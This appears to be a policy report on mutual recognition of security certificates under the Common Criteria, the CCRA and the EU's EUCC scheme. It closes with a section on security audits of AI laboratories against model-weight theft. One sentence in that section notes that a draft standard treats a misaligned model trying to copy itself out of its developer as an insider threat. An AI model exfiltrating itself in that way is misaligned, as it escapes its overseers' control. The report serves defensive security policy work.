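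Common profiles were slow to arrive, and they don't remove every difference either. In August 2013, Kurth counted 119 protection profiles on the portal, none of them cPPs. Even with a profile, results depend on what a laboratory can test. *SoK* (Patel 2026), a study by a former evaluator at an American laboratory, gives the example of a device that can both accept and start encrypted connections. Testing how it accepts them is easy, because the evaluator controls the other end. To test how it starts them, Patel sometimes had to copy test tools onto the device. Coverage was thinner where testing was harder, and the certificate didn't record the difference.

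Patel's experience at one laboratory between 2019 and 2021 shows how two laboratories could follow the same instructions and both record a pass, even though one tested more of the product than the other. It doesn't show how often this happens. Peer assessors could look for such differences by reading files from several schemes for the same type of device and comparing how each laboratory handled the awkward tests.

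### Shopping for a lenient laboratory or scheme

Commercial pressure could make certificates less comparable even if the written requirements are good. Under the Orange Book, the NSA evaluated products itself. The Common Criteria moved this work to commercial laboratories, which the vendor chooses and pays. Murdoch, Bond and Anderson point out in *How Certification Systems Fail* (2012) that a vendor will prefer a laboratory that asks fewer questions or finishes sooner. A laboratory that challenges every doubtful answer may therefore lose customers, and they report that laboratories with high standards complained of this.

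The certification body is supposed to prevent a race to the bottom, since it reviews each evaluation and can withdraw a laboratory's licence. Murdoch and colleagues knew of no case in which a certification body had withdrawn one. Perhaps no laboratory had deserved it, or certification bodies preferred to deal with weak laboratories quietly. Either way, laboratories may not have worried much about losing their licences.

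According to slides from ACSAC (2005), a computer security conference, the American scheme implicitly assumed that developers disclosed all the vulnerabilities they knew of and that laboratories were competent, competitive and commercially viable. But a laboratory that has to compete for vendors' business has a reason to be less demanding than its competence would allow.

The best-known example from Murdoch and colleagues is a payment terminal, the Ingenico i3300. An attacker could cut a small hole in the case and hook a paperclip onto a line that carried customers' PINs unencrypted. The protection profile for such terminals required a high probability of detecting such tampering, or an automatic response to it. The example is easy to misread because the terminal's advertising said that it had passed a Common Criteria evaluation, but no government certification body was involved. A licensed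 laboratory had evaluated it under a programme run by APACS, the British banks' association, which called such devices "evaluated" rather than "certified". Murdoch and colleagues could not find out which laboratory it was, and they were refused a copy of the report.

This case is therefore evidence of what can happen when nobody supervises the laboratory. It supports the arrangement's choice to focus on certification bodies, but it can't be used to judge how well peer assessment works, because there was no certification body to assess.

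If every member accepts every scheme's certificates, a vendor can look for the most lenient country as well as the most lenient laboratory. That country's government may welcome the business, while buyers in other countries bear most of the risk. Peer assessment is the arrangement's main defence against vendors choosing a country for its leniency, so such choices would test it directly.

There is no good public evidence that vendors choose schemes in this way. According to *Defining Security Requirements with the Common Criteria* (2022), the French, German and Dutch schemes had issued the most certificates by the end of 2021. Issuing many certificates doesn't show that a scheme is lenient, because vendors would also be attracted to a respected scheme, or to one whose certifiers had long experience with their type of product. The German and Dutch rule on ageing certificates suggests that,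 for smart cards at least, vendors aren't simply choosing the least demanding scheme.

States may also have motives of their own. Kallberg (2012), in *The Common Criteria Meets Realpolitik*, lists the militarisation of cyberspace among the pressures on the standard, along with its rigid framework and rapid technological change, and his subtitle refers to "potential betrayal". Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues (2023), in *sec-certs*, mention a similar political concern in their review of earlier research, that an international standard that relies on alliances is fragile because the alliances may not last.

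The CCRA has no permanent inspectors to watch for changes in a government's behaviour between assessments. Such inspectors could follow the same schemes every year and compare their files, but they would need access to the vendors' secrets that members already hesitate to show each other, and a well-hidden favour would still be hard to detect. There seems to be no public case of a member knowingly certifying a flawed product under the arrangement, though such a case would probably stay secret.

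### Known vulnerabilities in certified products

Another approach is to check what happened to products after they were certified. Janovsky and colleagues, at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic, downloaded the portal's records of 1,631 active and 3,725 archived certificates. Their software searched for each product in the National Vulnerability Database, the US government's public catalogue of security flaws, by comparing vendors, product names and version numbers. When two of the researchers checked the results for 100 certificates by hand, 89% of the matches were correct.

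The software linked 362 certificates, about 7% of the total, to at least one known vulnerability. The real share is almost certainly higher, because the software could match only 684 certificates to any product in the database. More than half of those 684 had a vulnerability, but the matched products are probably worse than average, since a product often enters the database because someone has reported a flaw in it.

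None of the researchers' questions concerned differences between countries. Their data are public, so someone else could count vulnerabilities by scheme, but the result would be hard to interpret. Smart-card flaws are rarely recorded in the American database, and Janovsky and colleagues found only two distinct flaws there that affected certified cards. A scheme that mainly certified smart cards would therefore look excellent. The American scheme certifies only against protection profiles, so its mix of products also differs from those of other schemes.

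Small sample sizes also limit the comparison. Suppose 5% of one scheme's products and 10% of another's had a recorded vulnerability. A researcher would need about 430 certificates from each scheme to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. The average in the study was about 315 per scheme, and schemes as new as Qatar's have far fewer. Such statistics might reveal that a large scheme is very poor, but they can't confirm that the small ones are as good as the rest.

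The study offers some support for the higher levels. Leaving smart cards aside, products with higher EALs tended to have less serious flaws, with a correlation of −0.28 between EAL and average severity (on a scale from −1 to 1). EAL had almost no correlation with the number of vulnerabilities (−0.02). Because the data combined all the schemes, the levels probably have some shared meaning across countries. The support is modest, though, because the kinds of product that vendors submit at higher levels may also be less prone to serious flaws.

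About 41% of the vulnerabilities were already public when the product received its certificate, even though evaluators have to search public sources for known flaws. The evaluators didn't necessarily miss them. A vendor may have installed a patch that the software couldn't detect, or the flaw may have been in a part of the product outside the evaluation. The researchers counted flaws in every part of a product because they thought most users would expect a certificate to cover all of it.

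At least one case involved real flaws. Three years after a product was certified, its vendor issued an update that fixed three vulnerabilities, all of them public before the certificate was issued. Either the evaluators missed them or they judged that an attacker couldn't exploit them in the evaluated configuration. The certifier's file should show which, so a visiting team could find out in an afternoon. Assessors would learn how well a scheme checks its laboratories, without running any tests, if they routinely searched the database for the products they review and asked about any vulnerabilities published before the certificate.

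### Flaws in certified chips

Researchers have repeatedly found serious flaws in chips certified at high levels. Janovsky and colleagues traced four cases through the certificates, and the table uses their counts. In each case, an attacker could recover a private key, the secret that a card or chip uses to prove its identity or sign a document.

| Flaw | Certified product | Countries and years of the certificates examined | Extent |
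|---|---|---|---|
| ROCA (2017) | Infineon chips and the Estonian identity card | Germany, 2012; France, 2013 | 16 certificates directly affected, 119 more that refer to them |
| TPM-Fail (2019) | STMicroelectronics security chip for computers | France, 2018 | 6 certificates with vulnerable firmware |
| Minerva (2019) | Athena IDProtect smart card | France, 2009 and 2012 | 32 further certificates possibly affected |
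| Titan (2021) | NXP chips, including the one in Google's Titan security key | Germany, 2010 | 7 certificates directly affected, 15 more possibly affected |

EUCLEAK, which became public in September 2024, again involved Infineon's cryptographic code.

ROCA came from a mistake in how Infineon's software library generated keys. Chips containing the library passed evaluation in Germany, and an Estonian card that used it passed in France, so two experienced schemes missed the same flaw. This isn't a fair test of whether two independent evaluations would agree, so it is only weak evidence that the schemes' standards were similar. An evaluator of a finished card can reuse the chip's earlier evaluation, and the people who examined the card may never have studied the library.

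The flaw's discovery also showed how hard tracing a problem across borders can be. An affected Austrian company described a weakness in two German-certified products in a memo that went to all EU members on 20 June 2017. Estonia's government didn't realise that its own cards were affected until early September, shortly before municipal elections in which people could use them to vote online. Janovsky and colleagues later found that following the references between certificates would not have led from the products in the memo to the Estonian card, so someone would have had to recognise that both relied on the same library.

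Defenders of the Common Criteria can reply that a certificate covers only the claims in its Security Target, and in some cases they are right. Norway certified a network camera on the assumption that attackers couldn't connect anything to the local network. A flaw exploitable only from that network would not contradict the certificate, though it could still matter to the buyer. The reply is weaker for ROCA, because the faulty library was listed in the German certificates as an optional part of the product. Patel notes that the products were evaluated as resistant to highly capable attackers, but also that the evaluation method has no step that reliably finds an unknown flaw.

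CCRA members never promised to rely on certificates at the highest assurance levels. The limit for recognition was EAL4 when Germany certified the chips, and it is lower now. Estonia isn't a member of the arrangement. The chip flaws therefore show less about the CCRA as an agreement, but an EAL2 evaluation would have been even less likely to find them. Lowering the limit reduced what members promise each other without making the recognised certificates more reliable.

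It is also hard to tell what certification bodies did after learning of a flaw. The portal doesn't give the reason a certificate ended early, though Janovsky and colleagues recommend that it should. They found 43 certificates that had been valid for less than a year and were probably withdrawn. Only two of these belonged to products with a known vulnerability. Buyers would therefore struggle to find out if some schemes were much slower than others to withdraw certificates for flawed products.

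ROCA and Titan are little help in judging peer assessment, because assessors read what the laboratory and the certifier wrote, and neither could have written about flaws that nobody knew existed. In the Minerva case, the weakness was documented. The smart card used a certified cryptographic toolbox with a secure set of functions and a fast set, and the toolbox's Security Target described the fast set as having no protection against attackers who measure the chip while it works. The card's developer probably used the fast set by mistake. A careful certifier would have asked which set the card used, and a foreign assessor reading the file could have noticed if nobody had asked.

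## Commercial certifiers and the European scheme

In September 2006 the CCRA's Management Committee decided that a member's certificates could not come from a purely commercial certification body, or from more than one body in the same country. European Union law has allowed both since February 2025, and seven of the 18 members that issue certificates are EU countries. The members have found a way to keep recognising European certificates that depends on governments reviewing the private certifiers' work.

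### The 2006 bar

Two consuming members that wanted to start issuing certificates had asked about having multiple certification bodies (CBs) in one country and about commercial CBs. The committee settled the matter in the CCRA's *Multiple CBs within one country / Commercial CBs* (2006). It conceded that some clauses of the arrangement would permit either structure. But it read the preamble and various articles and annexes as relying on government organisations to build trust in each other's technical judgement and to keep their work consistent through open debate. It also pointed out that only government agencies can be members, and that similar limits apply to who can join committees and working groups.

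Trust of this kind depends on regular contact. If German and Japanese certifiers disagree about how thoroughly a laboratory should attack a firewall, their agencies can argue about it at the next CCRA meeting. A private certifier would have no seat there and would learn the outcome from its government. If a country had five certifiers, the other members would also have to trust its government to keep all five consistent.

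The committee also had practical doubts about commercial certifiers. It questioned whether they could license laboratories competently, keep secrets, resist people with a financial interest in the result, afford as much oversight as government bodies, and take part in shadow certifications. The doubt about cost is probably the strongest. A certifier that spends an extra week questioning a laboratory has to charge someone for it, and vendors can go to a cheaper competitor, so certifiers would be under the same commercial pressure as the laboratories they supervise.

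These doubts hardly apply to a country with several public certifiers, and the committee gave little separate reason for excluding that case. The arrangement's founders had accepted that private bodies could do the work, so the ban makes most sense as a decision about whom governments were willing to rely on.

### What European law changed

The EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019 (Regulation 2019/881, in the consolidated text on EUR-Lex) provides for certificates at three levels, "basic", "substantial" and "high". Accredited bodies, public or private, issue certificates at the lower two levels unless a particular scheme reserves them for public bodies. The national cybersecurity certification authority, a supervisor that each EU country designates, issues certificates at level "high". It can let another certifier issue them, either by approving each one in advance or by delegating the task generally.

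EUCC, the first scheme under the Act, has only the upper two levels, "substantial" and "high". The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024) separates them by how hard evaluators search for exploitable weaknesses, which the Common Criteria grade from 1 to 5 under the code AVA_VAN. Grades 1 and 2 count as "substantial" and grades 3 to 5 as "high". A commercial certifier needs only accreditation to certify at "substantial". For "high", it also needs authorisation from the national authority, which interviews its staff and reviews at least one pilot certification.

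EUCC replaced the national Common Criteria schemes in the EU, which had to stop accepting new applications in February 2025 and finish their remaining work within another year. An EU government could still run a public certifier under the new rules, but it could no longer keep private certifiers out of the market by maintaining a national scheme.

One of the new commercial certifiers belongs to atsec, the evaluation company whose experts had criticised the CCRA's retreat to EAL2. It is authorised up to grade 4. By early 2026 it had several EUCC certifications in progress and had approved two laboratories to work with, one in Sweden and one in Germany, both of them atsec companies. Its certifiers will therefore have to challenge colleagues from the same group. They may well do so properly, but this sort of situation worried the committee in 2006, and a foreign assessor would want to read the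 files from these evaluations first.

### A second review for the CCRA mark

The Management Committee responded on 19 March 2025 with CCMC-011, a paper on the coexistence of the two systems. If a European public certifier is also an authorising participant in the CCRA, other members recognise its EUCC certificates as they did its earlier ones, according to the *EUCC* page of ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

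A certificate from a commercial certifier needs an additional review. A government body that is itself an authorising member has to examine each certification before the certificate can carry the CCRA mark, which shows foreign buyers that the arrangement covers it. For a firewall, the process would run as follows:

1. The vendor applies to the commercial certifier, and the government body reviews the application. It could presumably object at this point to a Security Target that leaves out the firewall's main functions.
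2. The laboratory evaluates the firewall and the commercial certifier reviews the laboratory's work.
3. The government body reviews the final report and either permits the mark or refuses it.

The model is the Dutch scheme, which already combines private certifiers with public oversight. ENISA allows the oversight to run throughout a certification or to come at the end. A late review is less work for the government, but if it uncovers a gap in the testing, the vendor may have to pay for the laboratory to reopen a finished evaluation.

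If the government body refuses the mark, the European certificate remains valid. A ministry in Vienna would have to recognise the firewall's certificate under EU law, but one in Tokyo would not. A foreign buyer can't tell from a missing mark whether the government found the certifier's work too weak or the vendor never asked for the mark because it sells only in Europe.

The committee's solution keeps the principle behind the 2006 bar, because a government still vouches for every recognised certificate. However, two organisations now review the same laboratory report. The government's review may catch little unless it is thorough, in which case it repeats much of the commercial certifier's work. The government also needs staff who can recognise a poor evaluation, even though companies now do the daily work of certification.

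If officials stop certifying products themselves, peer assessment could eventually be affected too, because the CCRA requires its assessors to have worked as certifiers. In Sweden, officials now oversee private certifiers. Those who used to certify products still qualify as assessors, but it is unclear whether a newcomer who has only overseen certifiers would.

Countries that are only consuming members of the CCRA, such as Austria, issue no CCRA certificates and have no government body that could grant the mark. An Austrian certifier could sell certificates valid throughout the EU, but vendors with customers in Japan or the United States would have a reason to use a certifier in another country.

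Under the coexistence paper, periodic assessments should cover both the commercial certifiers and the government body that oversees them, though assessors might visit only a sample of the certifiers. Sampling could leave a weak certifier unvisited for years. Assessors could avoid this by choosing the certifiers whose work the government body has most often sent back, if it keeps a record of those cases.

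### The EU's peer assessment of certifiers

The EU has its own peer assessment for certification bodies, public or commercial, that issue EUCC certificates at level "high". It resembles the CCRA's periodic assessment, and the two can share evidence because an EU team may reuse results up to five years old from an equivalent procedure. But the EU assessment is compulsory, covers more and ends in a published report.

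Each team has at least two experts, who must come from certification bodies in different member states. They need two years' experience as certifiers, and if the assessment concerns a specialised field such as smart cards, the experience must be in that field. The CCRA has no such requirement. The authority that supervises the certifier attends as an observer, along with at least one other national authority.

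The team analyses at least two product evaluations at level "high". In the specialised fields it must also visit the laboratories and interview their evaluators about particular methods of attack, such as extracting a key from a chip by measuring its power consumption. An evaluator who has only copied the right phrases into a report will find it harder to explain such an attack to an expert. The CCRA does not require its assessors to hold these interviews.

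After the visit, the team grades each non-conformity by severity, and the certifier comments and commits to corrections. The report then goes to the European Cybersecurity Certification Group, on which the national authorities sit. The group can set a deadline for corrections and issue a negative opinion if the certifier misses it. ENISA publishes the opinion and the report without sensitive material. Both systems assess some certifiers, such as Germany's BSI, so the public should eventually see the kind of findings about them that the CCRA keeps confidential.

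A negative opinion does not stop a certifier from working. The certifier's own country decides that: its national authority has to withdraw the certifier's authorisation if the certifier no longer meets the conditions, and its national accreditation body can suspend or revoke the accreditation. If the certifier is part of the national authority, the authority's staff would be deciding about their own colleagues, though the Cybersecurity Act requires the authority to keep certification and supervision strictly separate. Much of the pressure on a certifier may still come from embarrassment, because vendors can read the opinion and choose a different certifier.

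The EU's peer assessment has two gaps that matter to other CCRA members. The first is that it can come years after a certifier starts work. Foreign experts examine a new CCRA scheme before other members recognise its certificates, but under EUCC the national authority alone decides when a certifier can start. A certifier authorised in 2025 might not have its first foreign assessment until 2030.

The other gap is that EUCC requires no peer assessment at level "substantial". An EAL2 evaluation includes a grade 2 search for weaknesses, which EUCC treats as "substantial", and EAL2 is the highest level the CCRA recognises for a product without a cPP. A commercial certifier could therefore specialise in certificates that the CCRA recognises and never undergo peer assessment under EUCC. For those certificates, the government review that CCMC-011 requires may be the only check by a public body before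 a foreign ministry relies on the result.

### Peer review of the authorities

A separate EU procedure, called peer review, examines the national authorities that supervise the certifiers. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2540* (2025) sets the schedule and the method. Two authorities from other countries carry out each review with the European Commission. The reviewers start from a self-assessment questionnaire and documents, conduct interviews and spend at most three working days on site.

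The reviewers check whether the authority separates certification from supervision, how it authorises and monitors certifiers, and whether it can enforce the withdrawal of a certificate. They also check whether the staff who issue certificates at level "high" have the right expertise.

| | CCRA periodic assessment | EUCC peer assessment | EU peer review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who undergoes it | National certification body | Each certifier that issues at level "high" | National supervisory authority |
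| Interval | At most five years | At most five years | Five years |
| Team | At least two experts from other members | At least two experts from certifiers in different member states | Two foreign authorities and the Commission |
| Time on site | Up to five working days | No fixed limit | Up to three working days |
| Published result | Normally none | Opinion and edited report | Summary |
| After a bad result | Six months to respond, then a unanimous decision | Deadline for corrections, then a negative opinion | Guidelines or recommendations |

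The EU has also solved the staffing problem that the CCRA left open. According to ENISA's *The concept of Peer Reviews*, there will be 30 reviews between 2026 and 2030, covering the 27 EU countries, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. Each review needs two reviewing authorities, and every country's authorities must take part in at least two reviews, which is enough to fill all 60 places. If too few volunteer in a given year, the Commission chooses who takes part, whereas nobody can compel a CCRA member in this way.

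An authority can ask the Commission to postpone its review in exceptional circumstances, and the Commission assesses the request. The authority has no right to end a review because the findings look bad. If it disputes them, it can have its response attached to the final report, and the published summary includes that response or agreed parts of it. The Commission could ultimately sue a country that ignored its duties under the Cybersecurity Act, whereas the CCRA gives its members no such power over each other.

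Reviewers need less technical experience than CCRA assessors. Either two years of work at a national authority or having observed two earlier reviews is enough. Spain and Malta, which is not a CCRA member, reviewed Germany's authority in May 2026. A Maltese official can determine whether BSI's certifiers and supervisors report to different managers, but would find it harder to judge in two or three days whether the certifiers would notice a badly tested smart card.

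Each year, authorities must sample at least 4% of EUCC certificates, choosing them according to risk, which goes well beyond what the CCRA's procedures require. Suppose a country has 100 valid certificates, ten of them seriously flawed, and its authority checks four each year without repeating any. Even if it chose at random, it would have about a 90% chance of picking at least one flawed certificate within five years. A CCRA team that reads two files chosen at random has about a 19% chance.

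The comparison makes the EU look somewhat better than it is. When the authority samples a certificate, it can ask the certifier to review the product again, but the laboratory that did the original evaluation also does the reassessment. A laboratory that misunderstood a test the first time could easily repeat the mistake. The authority can bring in a different laboratory only after it has found that a certifier or laboratory broke the rules.

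### What has happened since March 2025

Peer reviews of the authorities have started on time. By September 2026, Slovakia, Germany and Malta had been reviewed, each with a two-day visit, according to ENISA's *Planning of Peer Reviews for 2026*. ENISA had published summaries for Slovakia and Germany. Sweden will be reviewed in December 2026 and the Netherlands in April 2027, so the two countries whose oversight of private certifiers matters most to the CCRA will be among the first dozen. France and Norway will not be reviewed until 2030.

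The CCRA has moved more slowly, at least in public. There is no sign that its members have revised either assessment procedure to cover commercial certifiers, and in March 2026 the Common Criteria Portal still referred countries planning to issue certificates to the 2006 ban. Belgium could be the first country to face this conflict. It can apply for authorising status from December 2026. If it did, EU law would let several private certifiers operate there, although the CCRA's published policy forbids them.

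Nobody seems to have published a count of European certificates that carry the CCRA mark. ENISA's market report of August 2026 includes EUCC data for the first time, but the announcement, *How is the market of cybersecurity assessments doing?* (2026), gives no figure. ENISA has to publish every EUCC certificate, so a reader could count the marks, but without the number of refusals, the count would not show whether governments examine these certificates critically or approve them all.

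The EUCC rules were amended again on 8 December 2025, after the coexistence paper. ENISA's *EUCC Certification Scheme* page lists the amendment's subjects as definitions, series of similar products, the maintenance of certificates, and technical documents. It does not list peer assessment.

ENISA calls the present solution short-term because it doesn't amount to full mutual recognition. EU countries that belong to the CCRA still accept Japanese or American certificates under that arrangement. These certificates would count under EUCC throughout the Union only if the issuing country had an agreement with the EU. That country would have to show that it has an independent public supervisor, effective penalties and a legal remedy for people who complain. For level "high", the agreement would also have to set up a joint mechanism equivalent to peer assessment. CCRA membership alone would not satisfy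 these conditions, since the arrangement creates no enforceable rights.

A larger revision may change the terms again. The European Commission's *The Cybersecurity Act 2* (2026), proposed on 20 January 2026, would repeal and replace the Cybersecurity Act. It would keep peer review between authorities and allow international recognition of European certificates based on equivalence, according to the European Parliament's *Cybersecurity Act 2* summary. It would also extend certification beyond products and services to the "cyber posture of entities", according to TechInformed's *EU Cybersecurity Act revamp aims to phase out high risk suppliers*. If Parliament and the member states adopt it, a certifier could assess how well a whole organisation protects itself, and the organisation could use the certificate as evidence that it complies with NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity law for important sectors.

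## Security audits of AI laboratories: which parts of such a system exist

No government yet appears to certify that an AI company can protect its models from theft, so other states have no such certificates to recognise. As of late 2026, some parts of a system that could issue them exist, mostly as drafts or as laws that take effect in 2028 and 2029.

### What an audit would certify

A certificate for a firewall covers one version of one product, whereas a security audit of an AI laboratory would assess whether an organisation protects certain assets against certain attackers.

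The most valuable asset is usually a model's weights, the numbers set during training. A thief who copies them can run the model without paying for the training and try to remove the developer's safeguards. The audit would also have to cover research systems, where a thief could find the code and methods for building the next model.

The audit has to specify which attackers a company should withstand, because no company can keep out everyone. The best-known classification comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, most of them at RAND, an American research organisation. It defines five classes of attacker and five security levels. A company at the first level (SL1) can fend off only amateurs, one at SL3 can resist the more advanced criminal groups and dishonest insiders, and one at SL5 can withstand even a state that has made it a priority target. This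 summary of the levels comes from *Security*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI. The speaker had to estimate which levels developers have reached because the information isn't public.

The system being audited also changes daily. Suppose an auditor establishes on Monday that 40 employees can reach a model's weights, all from one guarded building. On Tuesday an engineer copies the weights to a second data centre to fix a fault, and six contractors there gain access. The auditor's finding is now wrong, although nobody has broken a rule. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn that an audit conclusion can become misleading in some respects within days or weeks. If a finding held for four weeks, it would be out of date for about 48 weeks before the next annual audit.

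They propose attaching conditions to each finding and cancelling the finding automatically if those conditions stop being met. Auditors would check slow-changing matters such as governance periodically, return after major changes or incidents, and use software to monitor whatever changes fastest. In the example, the finding about the 40 employees would lapse as soon as the weights moved. The drawback is that monitoring software needs a lasting connection to the developer's systems, which an attacker might also use.

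### The CCRA's parts and their AI counterparts

The table sets each part of the CCRA beside whatever comes closest to it in AI.

| Part of the CCRA | Nearest AI counterpart, October 2026 | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | RAND's five security levels, a draft standard for the highest level, and the security commitments in the EU's code of practice | A finished standard that several governments have adopted |
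| Evaluation method | General procedures for checking security controls, and proposed levels of audit depth | Agreed tests for each class of attacker |
| Evaluation laboratory | Private auditors, whom Illinois will require from 2028 and California will register from 2029 | A licence that depends on skill in security work |
| Certification body | No direct counterpart, though California plans to designate verification organisations | A body that reviews each audit before anyone relies on it |
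| Government sponsor | State agencies in the US, the EU's AI Office and national AI institutes | A national government that vouches for audits to other countries |
| Peer team | An international network of government institutes that test models together | Foreign experts who assess a country's auditors and their overseers |
| Public register | Audit summaries on developers' own websites, and a list of auditors in California | One list of audited developers with the scope, attacker class and expiry date |

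### Candidates for the standard

RAND's security levels began as a research framework. The benchmarks for each level are preliminary, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote RAND's report. The report identified 38 distinct ways to attack and estimated how feasible each was for each class of attacker. An auditor could use those estimates to decide which attacks a developer at SL3 has to withstand.

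*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a draft standard, version 0.1, for the top security level, SL5. It was written for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit whose technical group includes engineers from AI developers and government security specialists. The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to do so.

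The draft responds to the threat with requirements for buildings, networks, hardware and staff. Systems that use the weights directly sit in "weight enclaves", isolated areas inside a network with no outside connection. Each enclave stays within one facility, runs only approved code and has a physical limit on how fast data can leave. At a limit of one megabit per second, one terabyte of weights would take about 93 days to get out, even after an attacker had defeated every other protection. An auditor could check the limit by inspecting the equipment, and the result would stay valid until someone replaced that equipment, so requirements like this suit a periodic audit much better than a count of who has access.

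The draft still has large gaps as a basis for certificates. It concentrates on measures that take years to prepare and leaves many others to later versions. Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether private companies can vet their staff well enough without government help, or whether encrypted links between distant sites can withstand a hostile state. They count a misaligned model that tries to copy itself out of the company as a kind of insider threat, but this version has no measures specific to that threat.

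The draft also lets a developer's chief security officer or a site's security manager accredit the developer's own secure facilities. This is like letting a firewall vendor certify its own products. Governments that wanted to rely on the accreditation would have to assign it to someone else.

Protecting the weights isn't enough if a competitor can learn how to train an equally good model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, published on 20 July 2026, extends the earlier framework to techniques and design knowledge. It identifies 44 methods of attack and proposes five further security levels. A brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can give away some insights, so an auditor would find it much harder than with weights to confirm that they haven't leaked. RAND calls the new framework "descriptive rather than prescriptive", so it can help a company choose a level of protection but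 doesn't oblige it to meet one.

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (July 2025) has the clearest government backing. A company that signs its safety and security chapter sets a security goal stating which attackers it intends to withstand, which must include insiders and outside groups that don't work for a state. The company is supposed to use the protective measures listed in the chapter or alternatives that achieve the same objectives. This gives an auditor a minimum to test against, though each company chooses the rest of its goal. But signing is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign in 2025. Compliance also doesn't produce a certificate that Japan or Canada could recognise.

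Developers can already obtain ordinary security certificates under ISO/IEC 27001, an international standard for how an organisation manages information security. Accredited certifiers audit them at least once a year. But each developer chooses the scope of the audit and assesses its own risks, and the certificate doesn't specify a class of attacker. A foreign ministry could learn from it that a developer manages security in an orderly way, but not whether an intelligence service could steal the weights.

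### How an auditor would test security

NIST's catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, has a companion volume that explains how to assess the controls by examining documents, interviewing staff and testing equipment. The SL5 draft adds its requirements to that catalogue, so auditors could use the companion volume for the controls the two share. They would still need new procedures for controls specific to AI, such as those on weight enclaves.

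Penetration testing is also harder at an AI laboratory than on a product. Evaluators can attack a spare copy of a firewall for weeks without disturbing anyone, but an AI developer has only one set of working data centres. A mistake there could stop a training run or expose the model weights that the test was meant to protect.

No auditor could realistically simulate an attack by the most capable attackers. The SL5 draft assumes an operation comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion and a state's infrastructure behind them. An SL5 certificate would therefore mean that the required controls were in place and that smaller attacks had failed, and governments would have to judge whether this was enough. At the lower levels, a skilled team could imitate the attackers much more closely.

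Brundage and colleagues deal with a separate question, how far an auditor has to take the developer's word. They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which resemble the EALs of the Common Criteria in that they describe the depth of checking:

- **AAL-1** matches the best current practice. The auditor still relies heavily on information from the company.
- **AAL-2** gives the auditor more confidential information and a view of the whole company. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a near-term goal for the leading developers.
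- **AAL-3 and AAL-4** are not yet feasible. Only at the highest level could an auditor rule out significant deception by the company.

A certificate would need to give both the security level and the assurance level. "SL4 at AAL-1" would mean that a developer claims strong protection but the auditor has checked little of it. Until the higher assurance levels become feasible, no audit can rule out that a developer is hiding a poorly protected copy of its weights.

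### The Illinois audits

California and New York require developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks, but neither state's law requires an independent audit, according to the law firm Cooley (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) does require one. From 1 January 2028, developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations must hire an independent auditor every year.

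The audit covers security only indirectly. A developer must publish and comply with a framework that describes its approach to ten subjects, including how it secures unreleased model weights against theft or tampering by insiders and outsiders. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied. The law doesn't specify which attackers the developer must withstand. Akerman, another law firm, describes the audits as a check on whether developers follow their own stated protocols.

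Auditing AI developers against their own security commitments can favour those that promise less. A developer that promises only to keep out amateur hackers, and does, gets a clean report. A developer that promises to withstand a foreign intelligence service and builds far better defences, but misses one of its own requirements, gets a report that lists a deviation. A Security Target has the same weakness, since a vendor can claim little and deliver it. But Common Criteria certificates use a shared vocabulary for claims and record how much checking took place, and audits of AI laboratories lack both.

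The developer chooses and pays the auditor, and no public body approves the choice. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor must have worked with people who have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. The law doesn't mention security expertise, so a firm that is good at testing models for dangerous behaviour could qualify without having inspected a data centre.

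The auditor has broader access by comparison and can see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer has published. The developer can require auditors to read sensitive papers on its premises and can restrict note-taking, much as CCRA hosts do with visiting assessors.

Officials are entitled only to a redacted copy of the report. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes this copy and a summary on its website, and sends the copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. Officials may sometimes hold an unredacted version, and the law provides for this by exempting such versions from freedom-of-information requests. The full findings may therefore never reach anyone outside the developer and the auditing firm, unlike those in a laboratory's report under the CCRA.

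A foreign government can read the published report, but the law gives it no basis for relying on the audit. Illinois does provide for one kind of recognition, in which the agency designates federal rules as equivalent and a developer can comply with those instead. The federal rules must meet several conditions, including audit requirements at least substantially equivalent to the state's. This recognition is one-way and applies only within the United States. A developer that had passed a similar audit in Britain or Japan would still need one for Illinois, although the law's requirements for auditors don't include being American.

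It will also be hard to tell how well these audits predict theft. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, but unauthorised access to weights counts as one in its own right only if it results in death or injury. If a spy copied a model a month after a clean audit, the developer might not have to report the theft under this rule, even if it noticed.

### California's two laws

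In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on outside checks of AI, CIO Dive reported. The first creates a register of auditors, and the second creates a process for designating organisations to verify AI systems.

Under AB 1405, reproduced in full in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), nobody may conduct a "covered AI audit" from 1 January 2029 without registering. The term means an audit of the controls that an AI system or model needs to comply with state law, so it covers security only where another state law requires security controls. California's frontier AI law requires no audit. An auditor working under the Illinois law would probably not need to register, since applicants must list on the registration form the Californian laws under which they work.

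Registration is much weaker than a CCRA laboratory's licence because it doesn't test competence. An applicant supplies its contact details, any accreditations, a description of its services in at most 500 words, and its standard audit procedure. The public register must state that California does not endorse the firms on it.

The rules on conduct are stricter. Auditors may not examine their own work, and a firm may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, was a company employee responsible for the matter under audit. Each report must describe anything in scope that the auditor didn't assess and any important gaps in access or evidence. This would be very useful to a foreign reader, because it would show what the auditor took on trust. But the law only requires the auditor to give the report to the audited company. The state can remove a firm that breaks the rules, after giving it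 a chance to respond.

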